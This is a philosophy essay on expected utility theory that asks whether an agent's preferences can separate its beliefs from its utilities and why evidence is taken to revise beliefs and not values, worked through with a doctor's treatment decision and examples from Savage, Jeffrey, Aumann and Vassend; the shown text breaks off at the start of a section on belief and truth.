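# Revising Utilities Instead of Beliefs, and the Case of Infinite and Lexical Utilities

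## Beliefs, utilities and what it means to revise each

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses when it does not know what will happen. It explains a choice by how likely the agent thinks each possibility is and how much it values what that possibility would bring. On the usual view, evidence changes the agent's beliefs but not its values. Whether that view is right depends a good deal on what beliefs and values are and how we would measure them.

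A decision problem starts with a list of states, which are the possible ways the world might be that matter to the choice and are outside the agent's control. The agent picks an act, and the act and the true state together determine the outcome. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, illustrated this with an omelet. Five good eggs are in a bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, is still in its shell. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and no omelet and five ruined eggs if it is rotten. Using the saucer yields an omelet either way, plus a saucer to wash. Savage defines an act as a function that assigns one outcome to each state. If the cook is also unsure whether one bad egg spoils the other five, the problem needs four states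 instead of two.

An agent's credence in a proposition is its degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 that obeys the rules of probability. The agent's utility function assigns each outcome a number that measures how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence in the state that would produce that outcome. The theory's one rule of choice is to choose an act with the highest expected utility.

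### A doctor's decision

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient for an infection, and has no test result yet. Her credence that the patient is infected is 0.1. The treatment works well but is unpleasant. With invented numbers, her problem looks like this:

| | Infected (0.1) | Healthy (0.9) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 80 | 90 | 89 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 100 | 90 |

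Treating has an expected utility of 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 90 = 89, slightly below the 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90 for not treating, so she should not treat. Treatment gains 80 points if the patient is infected and loses 10 if the patient is healthy, so it becomes the better choice once her credence in infection exceeds one in nine, about 0.111.

Either of two different changes would lead her to treat. If her credence rises to 0.12, treating scores 88.8 and not treating scores 88. If her credence stays at 0.1 but she comes to think the side effects less bad, so that treating a healthy patient is worth 92 to her, treating scores 90.8 and not treating scores 90. Someone who saw only this choice could not tell which change had occurred.

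### What the utilities measure

Utility in this sense covers everything that moves the agent, as in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, and is not the same as pleasure or welfare. It includes moral commitments, cravings and the wish to be a certain kind of person. A mother who knowingly accepts hardship for her children's sake may still be maximizing her expected utility. The doctor's 80 and 90 can likewise include her concern for the patient, her sense of duty and her fear of a lawsuit.

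The numbers come from comparing outcomes with gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To measure how strong these preferences are, we can find the chance of Cardiff that would make a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as attractive to the traveller as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The doctor's numbers work the same way. Her worst outcome has utility 0 and her best 100, so a utility of 80 for treating an infected patient means she regards that outcome as exactly as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst.

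This procedure doesn't fix the zero or the unit of the utility scale. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff can have utilities 0, 3/4 and 1, or equally well 1, 4 and 5. As with temperature scales, we can multiply all the numbers by a positive constant and add any constant, and the new function represents the same preferences. If we double the doctor's utilities and subtract 50, treating scores 128 and not treating scores 130, so the order is unchanged. Rescaling also preserves the ratios between differences in utility. The doctor's 80-point gain from treating the infected and 10-point loss from treating the healthy become 160 and 20, which is still a ratio of eight to one. This ratio sets her threshold at one in nine.

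Because the choice of zero and unit is free, adding 50 to every entry does not revise the doctor's utilities. She revises them only if she changes the relative sizes of the gaps, as she does when the 90 becomes 92 and the rest stay the same. The free choice of zero and unit also means that nobody can compare two people's utilities without further assumptions. Two people may give the same answers about lotteries even though one finds every destination splendid and the other dislikes them all but dislikes Cardiff least. Much the same problem arises in comparing one agent's utilities before and after a change of values.

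Philosophers also disagree about what utilities represent. In *Decision Theory*, Johanna Thoma distinguishes realists, who take utility to be a real psychological quantity such as strength of desire, from constructivists, who take it to be only a convenient summary of an agent's preferences. For a realist, a change of utility is a change in the agent's mind that may or may not affect its preferences. For a constructivist, nothing counts as a change of utility unless some preference changes.

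### The axioms behind the rule

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known argument for evaluating options by the probability-weighted average of their utilities. They began with an agent's preferences among lotteries, each of which offers specified outcomes with known probabilities, and put four conditions on those preferences.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
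- Transitivity: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: if it ranks A at least as high as B, then putting A in the place of B inside a larger gamble, with the rest of the gamble unchanged, never makes the gamble worse.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B than C, some gamble between A and C is worse than B and some other is better.

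Their theorem applies to a finite set of outcomes and an agent that treats a lottery over lotteries as the equivalent single lottery. The agent's preferences meet all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. That function is unique apart from its zero and its unit. An agent whose preferences meet the conditions therefore chooses as an expected utility maximizer would, even if it calculates nothing and has never heard of utility.

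All four conditions have critics. Completeness requires a rational person to be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this requirement is far from obvious. The best-known objection is to independence and comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Suppose a lottery has a hundred tickets. One option pays $2,400 on every ticket, and the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people choose the certain $2,400. If both options instead pay nothing on those 66 tickets, many of the same people switch to the chance of $2,500. Independence forbids the switch, because the $2,400 removed from those tickets was common to both options.

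One defence is that the outcomes were badly described. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* discusses a similar pair of choices, in which getting nothing after turning down a sure thing is frustrating in a way that getting nothing from a long shot is not. An agent who minds the frustration therefore faces two different outcomes. That seems fair in this case, but there must be limits on redescribing outcomes. As Thoma points out, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can deny that these preferences are cyclic by calling the first A a different outcome from the last. If outcomes can be divided without limit, the axioms exclude hardly anything. It also becomes harder to show that an agent's utilities have changed, since a defender of fixed utilities can often reply that the agent now faces a different outcome.

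The continuity axiom seems less plausible when the stakes are high. Many people feel that $10 is not worth any chance of death, yet they will accept a small one by crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill they dropped. Someone who really would not accept any chance of death for any sum of money would violate the axiom, and would need utilities ranked in strict tiers rather than on a single scale.

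### Savage's framework and Jeffrey's

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but doctors and cooks have to supply their own. Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone. If someone would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than win the same prize if it lands tails, she presumably thinks heads more likely. Savage stated axioms on preferences among acts under which preferences between bets of this kind determine a single credence function over states, along with a utility function over outcomes that is unique up to its zero and unit.

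We can infer her belief from the bet only if the prize is worth the same to her however the coin lands. Savage made it an axiom that the agent ranks outcomes the same way whichever state is actual. The axiom is plausible only if the description of an outcome includes everything the agent cares about. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the outcome has to be "lemonade in hot weather" rather than just "lemonade". This is why the doctor's table has four separate utilities rather than a single one for "treated".

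Savage's proof requires preferences over every act, meaning every way of assigning outcomes to states. When the descriptions of outcomes include the state, some of these acts make no sense. For example, the doctor would need to rank an act that leaves a healthy patient infected and untreated.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey did away with the separation in 1965. In his theory acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and the agent has both a credence in each proposition and a desirability for it, roughly how welcome the news would be that it is true. An act is a proposition the agent can make true. The desirability of a proposition is an average over the different ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is given that it is true:

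Des(A) = Des(A₁) × P(A₁ given A) + Des(A₂) × P(A₂ given A) + …

where A₁, A₂ and so on are mutually exclusive and together exhaust A. Because the weights are conditional on the act under evaluation, the theory can handle acts that make some states likelier. A smoker wondering how long she will live does not have to pretend that smoking has no bearing on it.

In this framework the doctor can ask how bad it would be for the patient to be infected. She can't ask this in Savage's framework, which assigns values only to acts and outcomes. Suppose she is undecided and thinks she is 50% likely to treat the patient, whether or not the patient is infected. The desirability of "the patient is infected" is then 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0 = 40. If she later becomes 90% confident that she would treat an infected patient, the desirability rises to 72. News of an infection is now much less unwelcome, even though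 she values each of the four outcomes in her table exactly as before.

The desirability of something can change without a change in what the agent ultimately cares about. Someone may want a hammer because they believe it will help them hang a picture, then stop wanting it when they learn that the wall is concrete. In Savage's theory, such learning doesn't change the utilities of outcomes, because of how the outcomes are specified. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of nearly everything depends on beliefs, and anyone who wants a set of more basic values has to specify it separately.

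Jeffrey's scheme also has drawbacks. It requires the doctor to have credences about her own future acts, which some philosophers think an agent cannot properly have while deciding. We can also infer less about an agent's credences from her preferences, because two credence functions can fit the same preferences in Jeffrey's theory while disagreeing about which of two propositions is more likely. And the theory does not entirely remove the need for Savage's categories. Skyrms (1990) observed that anyone applying it to a particular decision must still use causal judgment to pick out which propositions are the acts.

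### Two ways for a preference to change

The standard rule for revising credences is conditionalization. When an agent learns E, her new credence in any X is her old credence in X given E, which is her old credence in X and E together divided by her old credence in E. Suppose a cook has a dozen eggs, one of them brown, and has credence 0.01 that any given egg is rotten, independently of the others. She then learns that exactly one of the twelve is rotten. She has no more reason to suspect one egg than another, so her credence that the brown egg is rotten rises from 0.01 to 1/12, or about 0.083.

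According to Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, the rule is the right way to update exactly when the agent now fully believes E and E bears on every other proposition as it did before. The rule does not involve utilities, and standard theory has no corresponding rule for revising them.

Preferences can still change, in two ways. A commuter prefers the bus to the train, hears that the bus route will be closed for roadworks, and now prefers the train. This is a derived preference change, because it results from new information and an unchanged wish to get to work on time. Another person loved loud parties at twenty and at forty would rather have a quiet evening, though she still knows just as well what each is like. If that description is accurate, the change is fundamental, meaning that her underlying values have changed. Economists have tried to explain such cases away, and philosophers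 have tried to model them. The doctor who decides to treat because her credence rises to 0.12 undergoes a derived change, while the doctor who comes to care less about the side effects undergoes a fundamental one.

New information can cause either kind of change. A diver hears that a friend has drowned and never enjoys the sea again, although she already knew the exact risks and the news has not altered her estimate of them. The news caused her new preference but did not give her the kind of reason for it that the roadworks gave the commuter. A change is derived when the new preference follows from the old values and the new beliefs, so a change that comes after a piece of news is not necessarily derived.

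Both doctors end up treating the patient, so can we tell from an agent's preferences which kind of revision it has made? If we can tell the two kinds apart, is an agent ever permitted, or even required, to revise its utilities? And do the answers change when some utilities are infinite, or rank above all others, so that a very small credence can outweigh everything else in the table?

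## Whether preferences show which part is belief and which is utility

The essay *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two billionaire donors, April and Autumn, who both used to give to a malaria charity. Each thought that research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, had a 0.001% chance of working, and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. That comes to 100,000 lives in expectation, fewer than the charity could save with the same money. Later both switched to funding alignment research. April had raised her estimate of its chance of working to 10%. Autumn still put the chance at 0.001%, but moral arguments about the far future had persuaded her that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Both now value the research at a billion lives in expectation and fund it equally.

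April has changed a credence and Autumn a value, and the essay concludes that we cannot distinguish them from behaviour alone. That is clearly right for this one decision, as it was for the doctor who decided to treat. Savage's theorem derives a single credence function from an agent's preferences among acts, but the derivation relies on an assumption that no record of choices could confirm. So the theorem does not show that a complete record of preferences would distinguish a changed credence from a changed value.

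### The rescaling identity

Each state contributes its credence times a utility to an act's expected utility. If we raise the credence and lower the utility in proportion, that contribution stays the same.

To do this in general, choose any positive number k(s) for each state s. Multiply the credence in each state by its k(s), then divide the results by their total, K, so that they again add up to 1:

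P′(s) = P(s) × k(s) / K

Then divide every utility in that state by the same overall factor, k(s)/K:

u′(x, s) = u(x, s) × K / k(s)

Here u(x, s) is the utility of getting x in state s. The factors cancel, so P′(s) × u′(x, s) equals P(s) × u(x, s) in every state, and every act keeps its expected utility. (Dividing by k(s) alone would shrink all the scores by the same factor K, which only changes the unit.)

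In the doctor's problem, take k = 9 for "infected" and k = 1 for "healthy". Her credences of 0.1 and 0.9 both become 0.9, which add up to 1.8, so after normalising each is 0.5. The overall factors are 9/1.8 = 5 for the infected column and 1/1.8 = 5/9 for the healthy one. Dividing the utilities by these gives a new table:

| | Infected (0.5) | Healthy (0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 16 | 162 | 89 |
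| Do not treat | 0 | 180 | 90 |

The scores are still 89 and 90. This doctor thinks an infection is 50% likely, but treating an infected patient gains her only 16 points and treating a healthy one loses her 18, compared with 80 and 10 in the original table. Weighted by credence, the gain is 8 and the loss is 9 in both tables. Her preferences among acts can determine only these weighted amounts.

Nothing is special about 0.5. Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that we could assign the same credences to every agent who satisfies Savage's axioms and attribute all the differences in their behavior to their utilities. Preferences don't even show which states an agent rules out. If she is indifferent to what she gets in some state, she may be certain that the state won't occur, or she may think it quite likely but not care what she gets in it.

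### A bet on a wife's survival

A utility is state-dependent if the same prize is worth different amounts in different states. Savage's representation gives each outcome one utility whatever the state. If we start from such a function and rescale with unequal factors, the result is state-dependent. Allowing only state-independent functions therefore leaves just the original split. (In the doctor's table no outcome appears in both columns, so we would need to add a prize such as money, which she could receive either way.)

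Aumann (1987), in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, gave a case in which the restriction looks wrong. Karni (2017) recounts it in *States of nature and the nature of states*. A man loves his wife, who is ill and needs a dangerous operation to survive. He can bet $100 on her survival or on the toss of a coin. Even if he thinks she has exactly a 50% chance of surviving, he may prefer to bet on her survival, because the money would be nearly worthless to him without her.

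Suppose $100 is worth 100 to him if she lives and 20 if she dies. Betting on her survival has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 = 50. The coin pays out half the time in either case, so betting on it has an expected utility of 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 30. An observer who assumed he valued money the same either way would conclude he expects her to live. The observer could offer him bets at other odds and would then infer that his credence in her survival is 5/6.

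Savage conceded that the difficulty was serious, but argued that fitting many decisions into one framework may require some departures from common sense. In this example, he said he could imagine that the wife "dies medically and yet is restored in good health to her husband". The husband could then compare having $100 with her to having $100 without her in either medical state. Karni finds it far-fetched that people reason this way when they make decisions, and that seems right. Savage himself seems to have considered the problem unresolved, since he wrote that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

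Savage's axioms do not rule out the husband's attitude to money. They require him to rank outcomes the same way in every state, and he does, since he would rather have $100 than nothing whether his wife lives or dies. Multiplying the value of money by a positive number in one state does not change that ranking. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, therefore distinguishes state-independent preferences, which the axioms require, from state-independent utilities, which are a further assumption about the agent.

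Some kinds of state-dependence violate the axioms. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) imagines a husband who would become more cautious about money if his wife died, so that his utility for x dollars would be the square root of x instead of x. His credence that she will die is 0.5. He can bet on her death or on an event that has credence 0.1 and can happen only if she lives. If the prize is $100, the bet on her death has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the other bet has 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the prize is $9, the expected utilities are 1.5 and 0.9. His preferred bet changes with the prize, which Savage's axioms forbid, so an observer would know that something was wrong. If her death instead shrank his utility for money by a constant factor, his preference would not reverse in this way, and the observer would not have this evidence.

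Choosing the state-independent split is therefore a convention, unless we have some other reason to think that the agent has no stake in which state is actual. We usually have such a reason for a coin toss, but when the state is a spouse's illness, the evidence suggests that the agent does have a stake.

Every split predicts the same choices among acts, so some theorists have replied that the convention is harmless. But people often want to know an agent's beliefs for other purposes. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, describes a woman whose credence that her paralysed husband will recover is 10%. She will pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar were worth the same to her either way, this would imply a 90% credence in recovery, but a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. Her husband's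 employer, who will extend his contract only if his chance of recovery exceeds 80%, would be badly misled by inferring her credence from what she will pay for the insurance.

Rescaling changes less about utilities than about credences. Within any one state that the agent does not rule out, it preserves the order of the outcomes and the ratios between their utility differences. Baccelli notes that for most decision theorists, measuring utility means determining only this order and these ratios. But the doctor's threshold for treating depends on comparing an 80-point gap in one state with a 10-point gap in another, and rescaling changes comparisons across states.

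### The same problem in Jeffrey's theory

Jeffrey's theory doesn't have a separate set of prizes that could be worth the same in every state, so it cannot make Savage's assumption. It has a non-uniqueness of its own, which Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker identified. If P is the agent's credence function and V her desirability function, these two functions represent the same preferences:

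P′(X) = P(X) × (cV(X) + d)

V′(X) = (aV(X) + b) / (cV(X) + d)

The constants a, b, c and d must meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be positive, because otherwise the new utilities would reverse the ranking or rank all propositions equally. Second, cV(X) + d must be positive for every proposition X with positive credence, so that its new credence is also positive. Third, cV(X) + d must equal 1 when X is the proposition that is true in every case, so that the new credences add up to 1.

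Suppose an agent divides the possibilities into two cells and gives each credence 0.5. The first has desirability 1 and the second has desirability −1. Let a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1. The first cell's credence becomes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and its desirability 1/1.5 = 2/3. The second cell's credence becomes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and its desirability −1/0.5 = −2. The average is still zero, since 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.25 × 2. The agent regards the cells as equally likely under the first description, but under the second she thinks the good cell is three times as likely as the bad one.

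There is less freedom here than in the rescaling of Savage's states, where we could pick any positive factor for each state. The factor now depends on desirability, so two equally desirable propositions always keep the ratio of their credences. The constants are also limited, because they must not make any credence negative. With the numbers above, any proposition with desirability below −2 would get a negative credence. If desirabilities are unbounded both above and below, c has to be zero, and the credences are unique.

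Abram Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex* gives a geometric reading, which he credits to Scott Garrabrant and an earlier observation by Vladimir Nesov. Each proposition is an arrow from the origin, with its credence as the horizontal coordinate and credence times desirability as the vertical one, so the arrow's slope is the desirability. If A and B exclude each other, the arrow for "A or B" is the sum of their arrows. Preferences depend only on how the arrows lie relative to one another, so we can stretch, skew or rotate the whole drawing without changing them, as long as we don't reflect it. All the arrows must also stay on one side of some line through the origin, so that we can still read off positive credences.

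Demski's example is a traveller choosing between a left and a right path in one of two equally likely worlds. In Left World the left path is worth 1 and the right path −1. In Right World the left path is worth −0.5 and the right path 0.5. The traveller should go left. If we rotate the drawing by 30 degrees, left is still the better choice, but the credence in Left World now depends, oddly, on which path the traveller takes. Before the rotation it was 0.5 for either path. Afterwards it is about 0.25 given that the traveller goes left, and about 0.69 given that the traveller goes right.

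Demski suggests that probability and utility are meaningless in isolation, and that a credence might be better understood as how much an agent cares about what happens in a given world. That seems to go further than the geometry supports. As one reader objected, we can justify probabilities by requiring beliefs to be coherent, before bringing in utility. The rotation shows that preferences don't single out one direction as credence, but something else about the agent might. Joyce (1999) in effect accepts this by proving a Bolker-style theorem that starts from both probability and preference.

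### Other ways of identifying beliefs

Economists have proposed several ways to recover beliefs when utilities may depend on the state, and each uses more than ordinary choices among acts. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, ask the agent to rank lotteries that specify the chances of the states as well as the prizes. Their example is a football fan deciding whether to watch a game at the stadium or on television. Before hearing the weather forecast, he can say which he would choose if the chance of rain were 15%. He must also be able to compare sitting in the stadium in the rain with sitting at home while the sun shines.

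These rankings put utilities from different states on one scale. Preferences among ordinary acts give the products of credence and utility, and dividing these products by the utilities gives the credences. A consistency axiom requires the two sets of preferences to agree about what is better within any one state.

The doctor could say at what stated chance of infection treating and not treating would be equally good. If her answer is one in nine, she gains eight times as much by treating an infected patient as she loses by treating a healthy one, as in her original table. A doctor with the utilities in the rescaled table would answer 18/34, or about 53%.

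The weakness of the method is that many of the comparisons are hypothetical. Karni and Schmeidler admit that it is hard to imagine an actual choice between the stadium in the rain and the sofa in the sunshine. But they point out that people sometimes affect the chances of states, as when a traveller cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land.

Karni's later analysis of Aumann's case also needs a hypothetical choice. The husband imagines a treatment that is certain to save his wife, and then bets on whether the ordinary operation would have succeeded. Since his wife survives whether he wins or loses, the money is worth the same to him in both cases, and he should be indifferent between this bet and a bet on the coin. But Karni acknowledges that nobody could settle the bet if the imaginary treatment replaced the operation. Baccelli argues that every complete solution must likewise rely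 on preferences that go beyond choices.

Watching how an agent responds to evidence is of limited help as a substitute for asking hypothetical questions. Suppose a positive test is three times as likely if the patient is infected as if the patient is healthy. After a positive result, the original doctor's credence rises from 0.1 to 0.25, and treating scores 87.5 against 75. The rescaled doctor's credence rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and treating scores 52.5 against 45. Both doctors now treat, and they would keep making the same choices after any further evidence whose likelihoods they agreed on.

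Someone who adopts a false credence can still make the same choices if she also rescales what every alternative is worth in each state. A comment on the essay about the two donors might suggest otherwise. It describes a founder whose start-up has a 10% chance of earning $9 billion, but who finds it more comforting to imagine a 90% chance of earning $1 billion. Evidence that is twice as likely if the start-up will succeed than if it will fail raises 10% to about 18%, but raises 90% only to about 95%. The false credence would have to reach 164% to keep the expected profit right, because the founder has rescaled only one payoff.

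The two doctors do disagree about how likely a positive test is. If 90% of infected patients and 30% of healthy ones test positive, the original doctor has credence 0.36 in a positive result and the rescaled doctor has credence 0.6. If everyone, including the doctor, knows that 36% of such patients test positive, only the original table fits.

To apply the method in Tsakas's 2022 paper, suppose that the paralysed man is in a drug trial without knowing it, and that his wife knows he had a 50% chance of getting a placebo. We can offer her some bets on whether he got the drug or the placebo that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he doesn't. In either case his health is fixed, so a dollar is worth the same to her whether he got the drug or the placebo, and the factor of 81 cancels out.

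Suppose her bets imply a 20% credence that he got the placebo if he recovers and a 60% credence if he stays paralysed. Her overall credence in the placebo is 50%, so her credence in recovery, r, must satisfy 0.2r + 0.6(1 − r) = 0.5, which makes r 25%. That figure allows for the chance that he got the drug. Her credence that he will recover given the placebo is 0.2 × 0.25 / 0.5, or 10%, the same as her credence in recovery before anyone mentioned a trial.

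The method still assumes that she doesn't care which treatment he got once she knows how he is, and her choices can't test this assumption. Unpleasant side effects would undermine it. Tsakas compares the drug trial to an instrumental variable in econometrics, where researchers also replace an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. It is certainly easier to believe that she doesn't care about the treatment, given the outcome, than that she doesn't care whether her husband recovers. Tsakas also sees promise in a 2019 method by Jay Lu, which infers beliefs from how an agent's choices vary under different sources of information but may need many observations.

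### Beliefs as more than a summary of preferences

A constructivist about credences as well as utilities thinks that all these methods are meant to measure something that doesn't exist, and that no fact could make one of the doctor's two tables the right one. Mentalists are realists about both, and think that beliefs and desires help cause preferences and have other effects too.

The philosophers Meacham and Weisberg defend a view of this kind in *Rejecting Representationalism*. They note that we can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but that doesn't make it one. Likewise, a theorem that we can represent someone as having certain credences and utilities doesn't show that she has them. They imagine Sherlock Holmes acquiring the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty while somehow keeping his own preferences. The theorem would assign him the same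 credences and utilities as before, but these would now be wrong.

Meacham and Weisberg also point out that belief is connected to perception, memory and emotions such as fear as well as to preference. If that's right, the doctor's choices among treatments aren't the only evidence of her credence. She may also look for signs of infection, or be surprised when the laboratory finds none. This evidence isn't conclusive, since fear can change what people do without changing what they believe. But the rescaling identity counts against mentalism only if we are allowed no evidence besides preferences.

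April and Autumn would probably be easy to tell apart. April should accept a bet at 20 to 1 that alignment research will work, and Autumn should refuse it. The bet is a fair test only if each of them would value money about equally whether or not the research succeeded, which is doubtful when both think so much depends on it. We could also ask them why they switched. April would presumably mention something she had learned about the research, and Autumn would mention a moral argument. Either could be mistaken about her own reasons, but her answer would still give us evidence that her donation doesn't.

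## Why evidence is taken to change beliefs and not utilities

We can split one record of preferences into credences and utilities in many ways, and the same freedom exists when an agent learns something. In *Why change your beliefs rather than your desires?*, Olav Vassend (2021) points out that nothing in the formal theory prevents an agent from updating its utility function while keeping its probability function fixed. He adds that there are good arguments for updating utilities as well as probabilities. He argues that nothing justifies updating only beliefs, and that this raises a second puzzle. Hardly anyone responds to a medical test by changing what they value, and that still needs an explanation.

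### The doctor gets a test result

Suppose the doctor's patient tests positive. The test is positive for 90% of infected patients and 20% of healthy ones. Her credence that the patient was infected was 0.1, so her credence in "infected and positive" was 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and her credence in "healthy and positive" was 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, for a total of 0.27. If she conditionalizes, her credence in infection rises to 0.09/0.27, or 1/3. Treating now scores 86.7 and not treating scores 66.7, so she treats.

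She could instead leave her credence at 0.1 and multiply each utility by the likelihood of a positive result in that state:

| | Infected (0.1) | Healthy (0.9) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 72 | 18 | 23.4 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 20 | 18 |

These are the earlier scores multiplied by 0.27, so she again chooses to treat. Vassend's earlier paper, *Justifying the Norms of Inductive Inference* (2019), helps to explain why. It divides Bayesian updating into two steps. The combination step multiplies the credence in each state by the likelihood, and the normalization step divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1. Normalization changes every act's score by the same factor, so it can't affect the decision. In the combination step, the product of credence, likelihood and utility is the same whichever two we multiply first.

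The utility update looks stranger if we include the test result in the states. Before the test, the doctor had credences in four states: infected and positive (0.09), infected and negative (0.01), healthy and positive (0.18), and healthy and negative (0.72). Conditionalizing rules out the two states with a negative result. If she updates only her utilities, she keeps all four credences and sets every utility in those two states to zero. She has just read a positive result, yet she is still 73% confident that it was negative and assigns no value to what happens if it was. Her scores are again 23.4 and 18.

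She must not make both updates, because raising her credence to 1/3 and also using the new utilities would count the test twice. A positive result is 4.5 times as likely if the patient is infected as if the patient is healthy. Counting it twice squares that ratio to 20.25, as if two independent tests had come out positive. She would treat this patient either way. But if her credence had started at 2%, one positive result would raise it to about 8%, below her treatment threshold of 1/9 (about 11%). If she counted the result twice, she would act as though her credence were 29% and treat a patient she ought to leave untreated. With two independent tests, she could use one to update her credences and the other to update her utilities, as long as she kept track of which was which.

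### What good decisions require

One argument for conditionalization is that it leads to better decisions. Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, traces this argument to Savage, Good and Brown. Suppose an agent will learn something and then use its updated credences to make a decision. Calculated with its present credences, the expected utility of conditionalizing is at least as high as that of any other definite rule for revising credences, and higher for some decisions.

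In the clinic example, a doctor who ignored the test would never treat, and her expected utility would be 90. A doctor who conditionalizes treats only after a positive result. Before the test, that plan has an expected utility of 0.09 × 80 + 0.18 × 90 + 0.01 × 0 + 0.72 × 100 = 95.4. But a doctor who updates her utilities instead of her beliefs follows the same plan, so her expected utility is also 95.4.

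*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) presents Brown's version of the proof, which starts with the expected utilities of a conditionalizing agent and multiplies them by the prior credence in the evidence. This removes the normalization and leaves the same sums that the other doctor maximizes. The theorem compares ways of revising credences and assumes that the agent will act on the revised credences with its old utilities. It shows that the agent must respond to the evidence somehow, but not that it must do so by changing its beliefs.

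### What accuracy requires

Accuracy arguments score credences by how close they are to the truth, regardless of the choices they lead to. The ideal credence is 1 in a true proposition and 0 in a false one. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, proved that under certain conditions conditionalization is the only updating rule that maximizes the expected score. In Pettigrew's statement of the theorem, the main condition is that anyone with a given credence expects it to score better than any other. Without a condition like this, an agent could have reason to change its credences without learning anything.

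Squared error meets the condition. Suppose the doctor plans to have credence x in infection after a positive result. Her penalty will be (1 − x)² if the patient is infected and x² if the patient is healthy, so positive results contribute 0.09(1 − x)² + 0.18x² to her expected penalty. If she stays at 0.1, this contribution is 0.0747. Its minimum is 0.06, at x = 1/3, the credence that conditionalization gives her.

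In *An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, Pettigrew and Briggs (2018) reach the same rule without averaging over the doctor's prior credences. They score her prior credences and her updating plan together, and show that if the plan is definite but isn't to conditionalize, some other combination of prior and plan is more accurate however the world turns out.

These arguments assume that the agent will learn, with certainty, exactly one proposition from a fixed list of exclusive alternatives. Not all learning is like that, and Schoenfield (2017) and others deny that the alternatives always form such a list. Pettigrew gives examples where everyone can accept the assumption, such as reading a digital bathroom scale, and getting a laboratory result seems similar.

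The standard proofs also assume that the agent plans a single response to each piece of evidence. Pettigrew describes a meteorologist who thinks a hurricane has hit Panama City (credence 0.6) or Pensacola (0.2), both in Florida, or else Mobile (0.15) or Biloxi (0.05). If she learns that it hit Florida, conditionalizing gives her credences of 0.75 in Panama City and 0.25 in Pensacola. Suppose she plans to adopt either 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.8 and 0.2, without settling which, and has a similar plan for the other two towns. If we score this plan by averaging over the responses it permits, it does worse than conditionalizing. But if we treat her eventual response as one more fact about the world, she can have credences about it that make the open plan as good as any. Pettigrew sees no argument that forbids scoring it the second way.

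Other critics would replace conditionalization with a different rule in some cases. In *Fine-Grained Evidence* (2026), Yablo prefers another rule when learning that something is true also changes our view of what makes it true. Vassend argued in the same year that other ways of updating beliefs are sometimes more rational than conditionalization, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. But these disputes are about how, and how much, beliefs should change. Even on her open plan, the meteorologist becomes certain that the storm hit Florida, whereas the doctor who leaves all her credences alone still doubts the result in front of her. The accuracy arguments do show that the doctor's beliefs must change.

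Epistemic utility arguments support norms for attitudes "whose role it is to represent the way the world is", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), so they show nothing about a doctor's utilities. A doctor who conditionalizes and also multiplies her utilities by the likelihoods is just as accurate as one who only conditionalizes, but she makes worse decisions.

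That suggests combining the two arguments. Accuracy requires the doctor's credence to move to 1/3. To decide well, she must rank whatever acts are available by the products of her prior credences, the likelihoods and her original utilities. She can do both only if she keeps her original utilities in the states she hasn't ruled out, apart from changes that don't affect any choice. This appears to justify updating beliefs and not desires, so Vassend's negative answer seems too strong for agents whose credences can be accurate or inaccurate.

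A constructivist, who thinks credences are only a summary of preferences, can resist this argument. On that view, no fact makes the doctor's credence after the test 0.1 rather than 1/3, so she has no determinate credence whose accuracy could be measured. The argument also uses the utilities she has before the test to evaluate every plan. It shows that, by those utilities, she shouldn't let a test result change them, but it can't show that they were worth keeping.

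### Belief, truth and desire

A more familiar explanation is that belief aims at truth and desire doesn't. If a shop is shut, a belief that it's open is mistaken, but a desire for it to be open is frustrated and needn't be mistaken.

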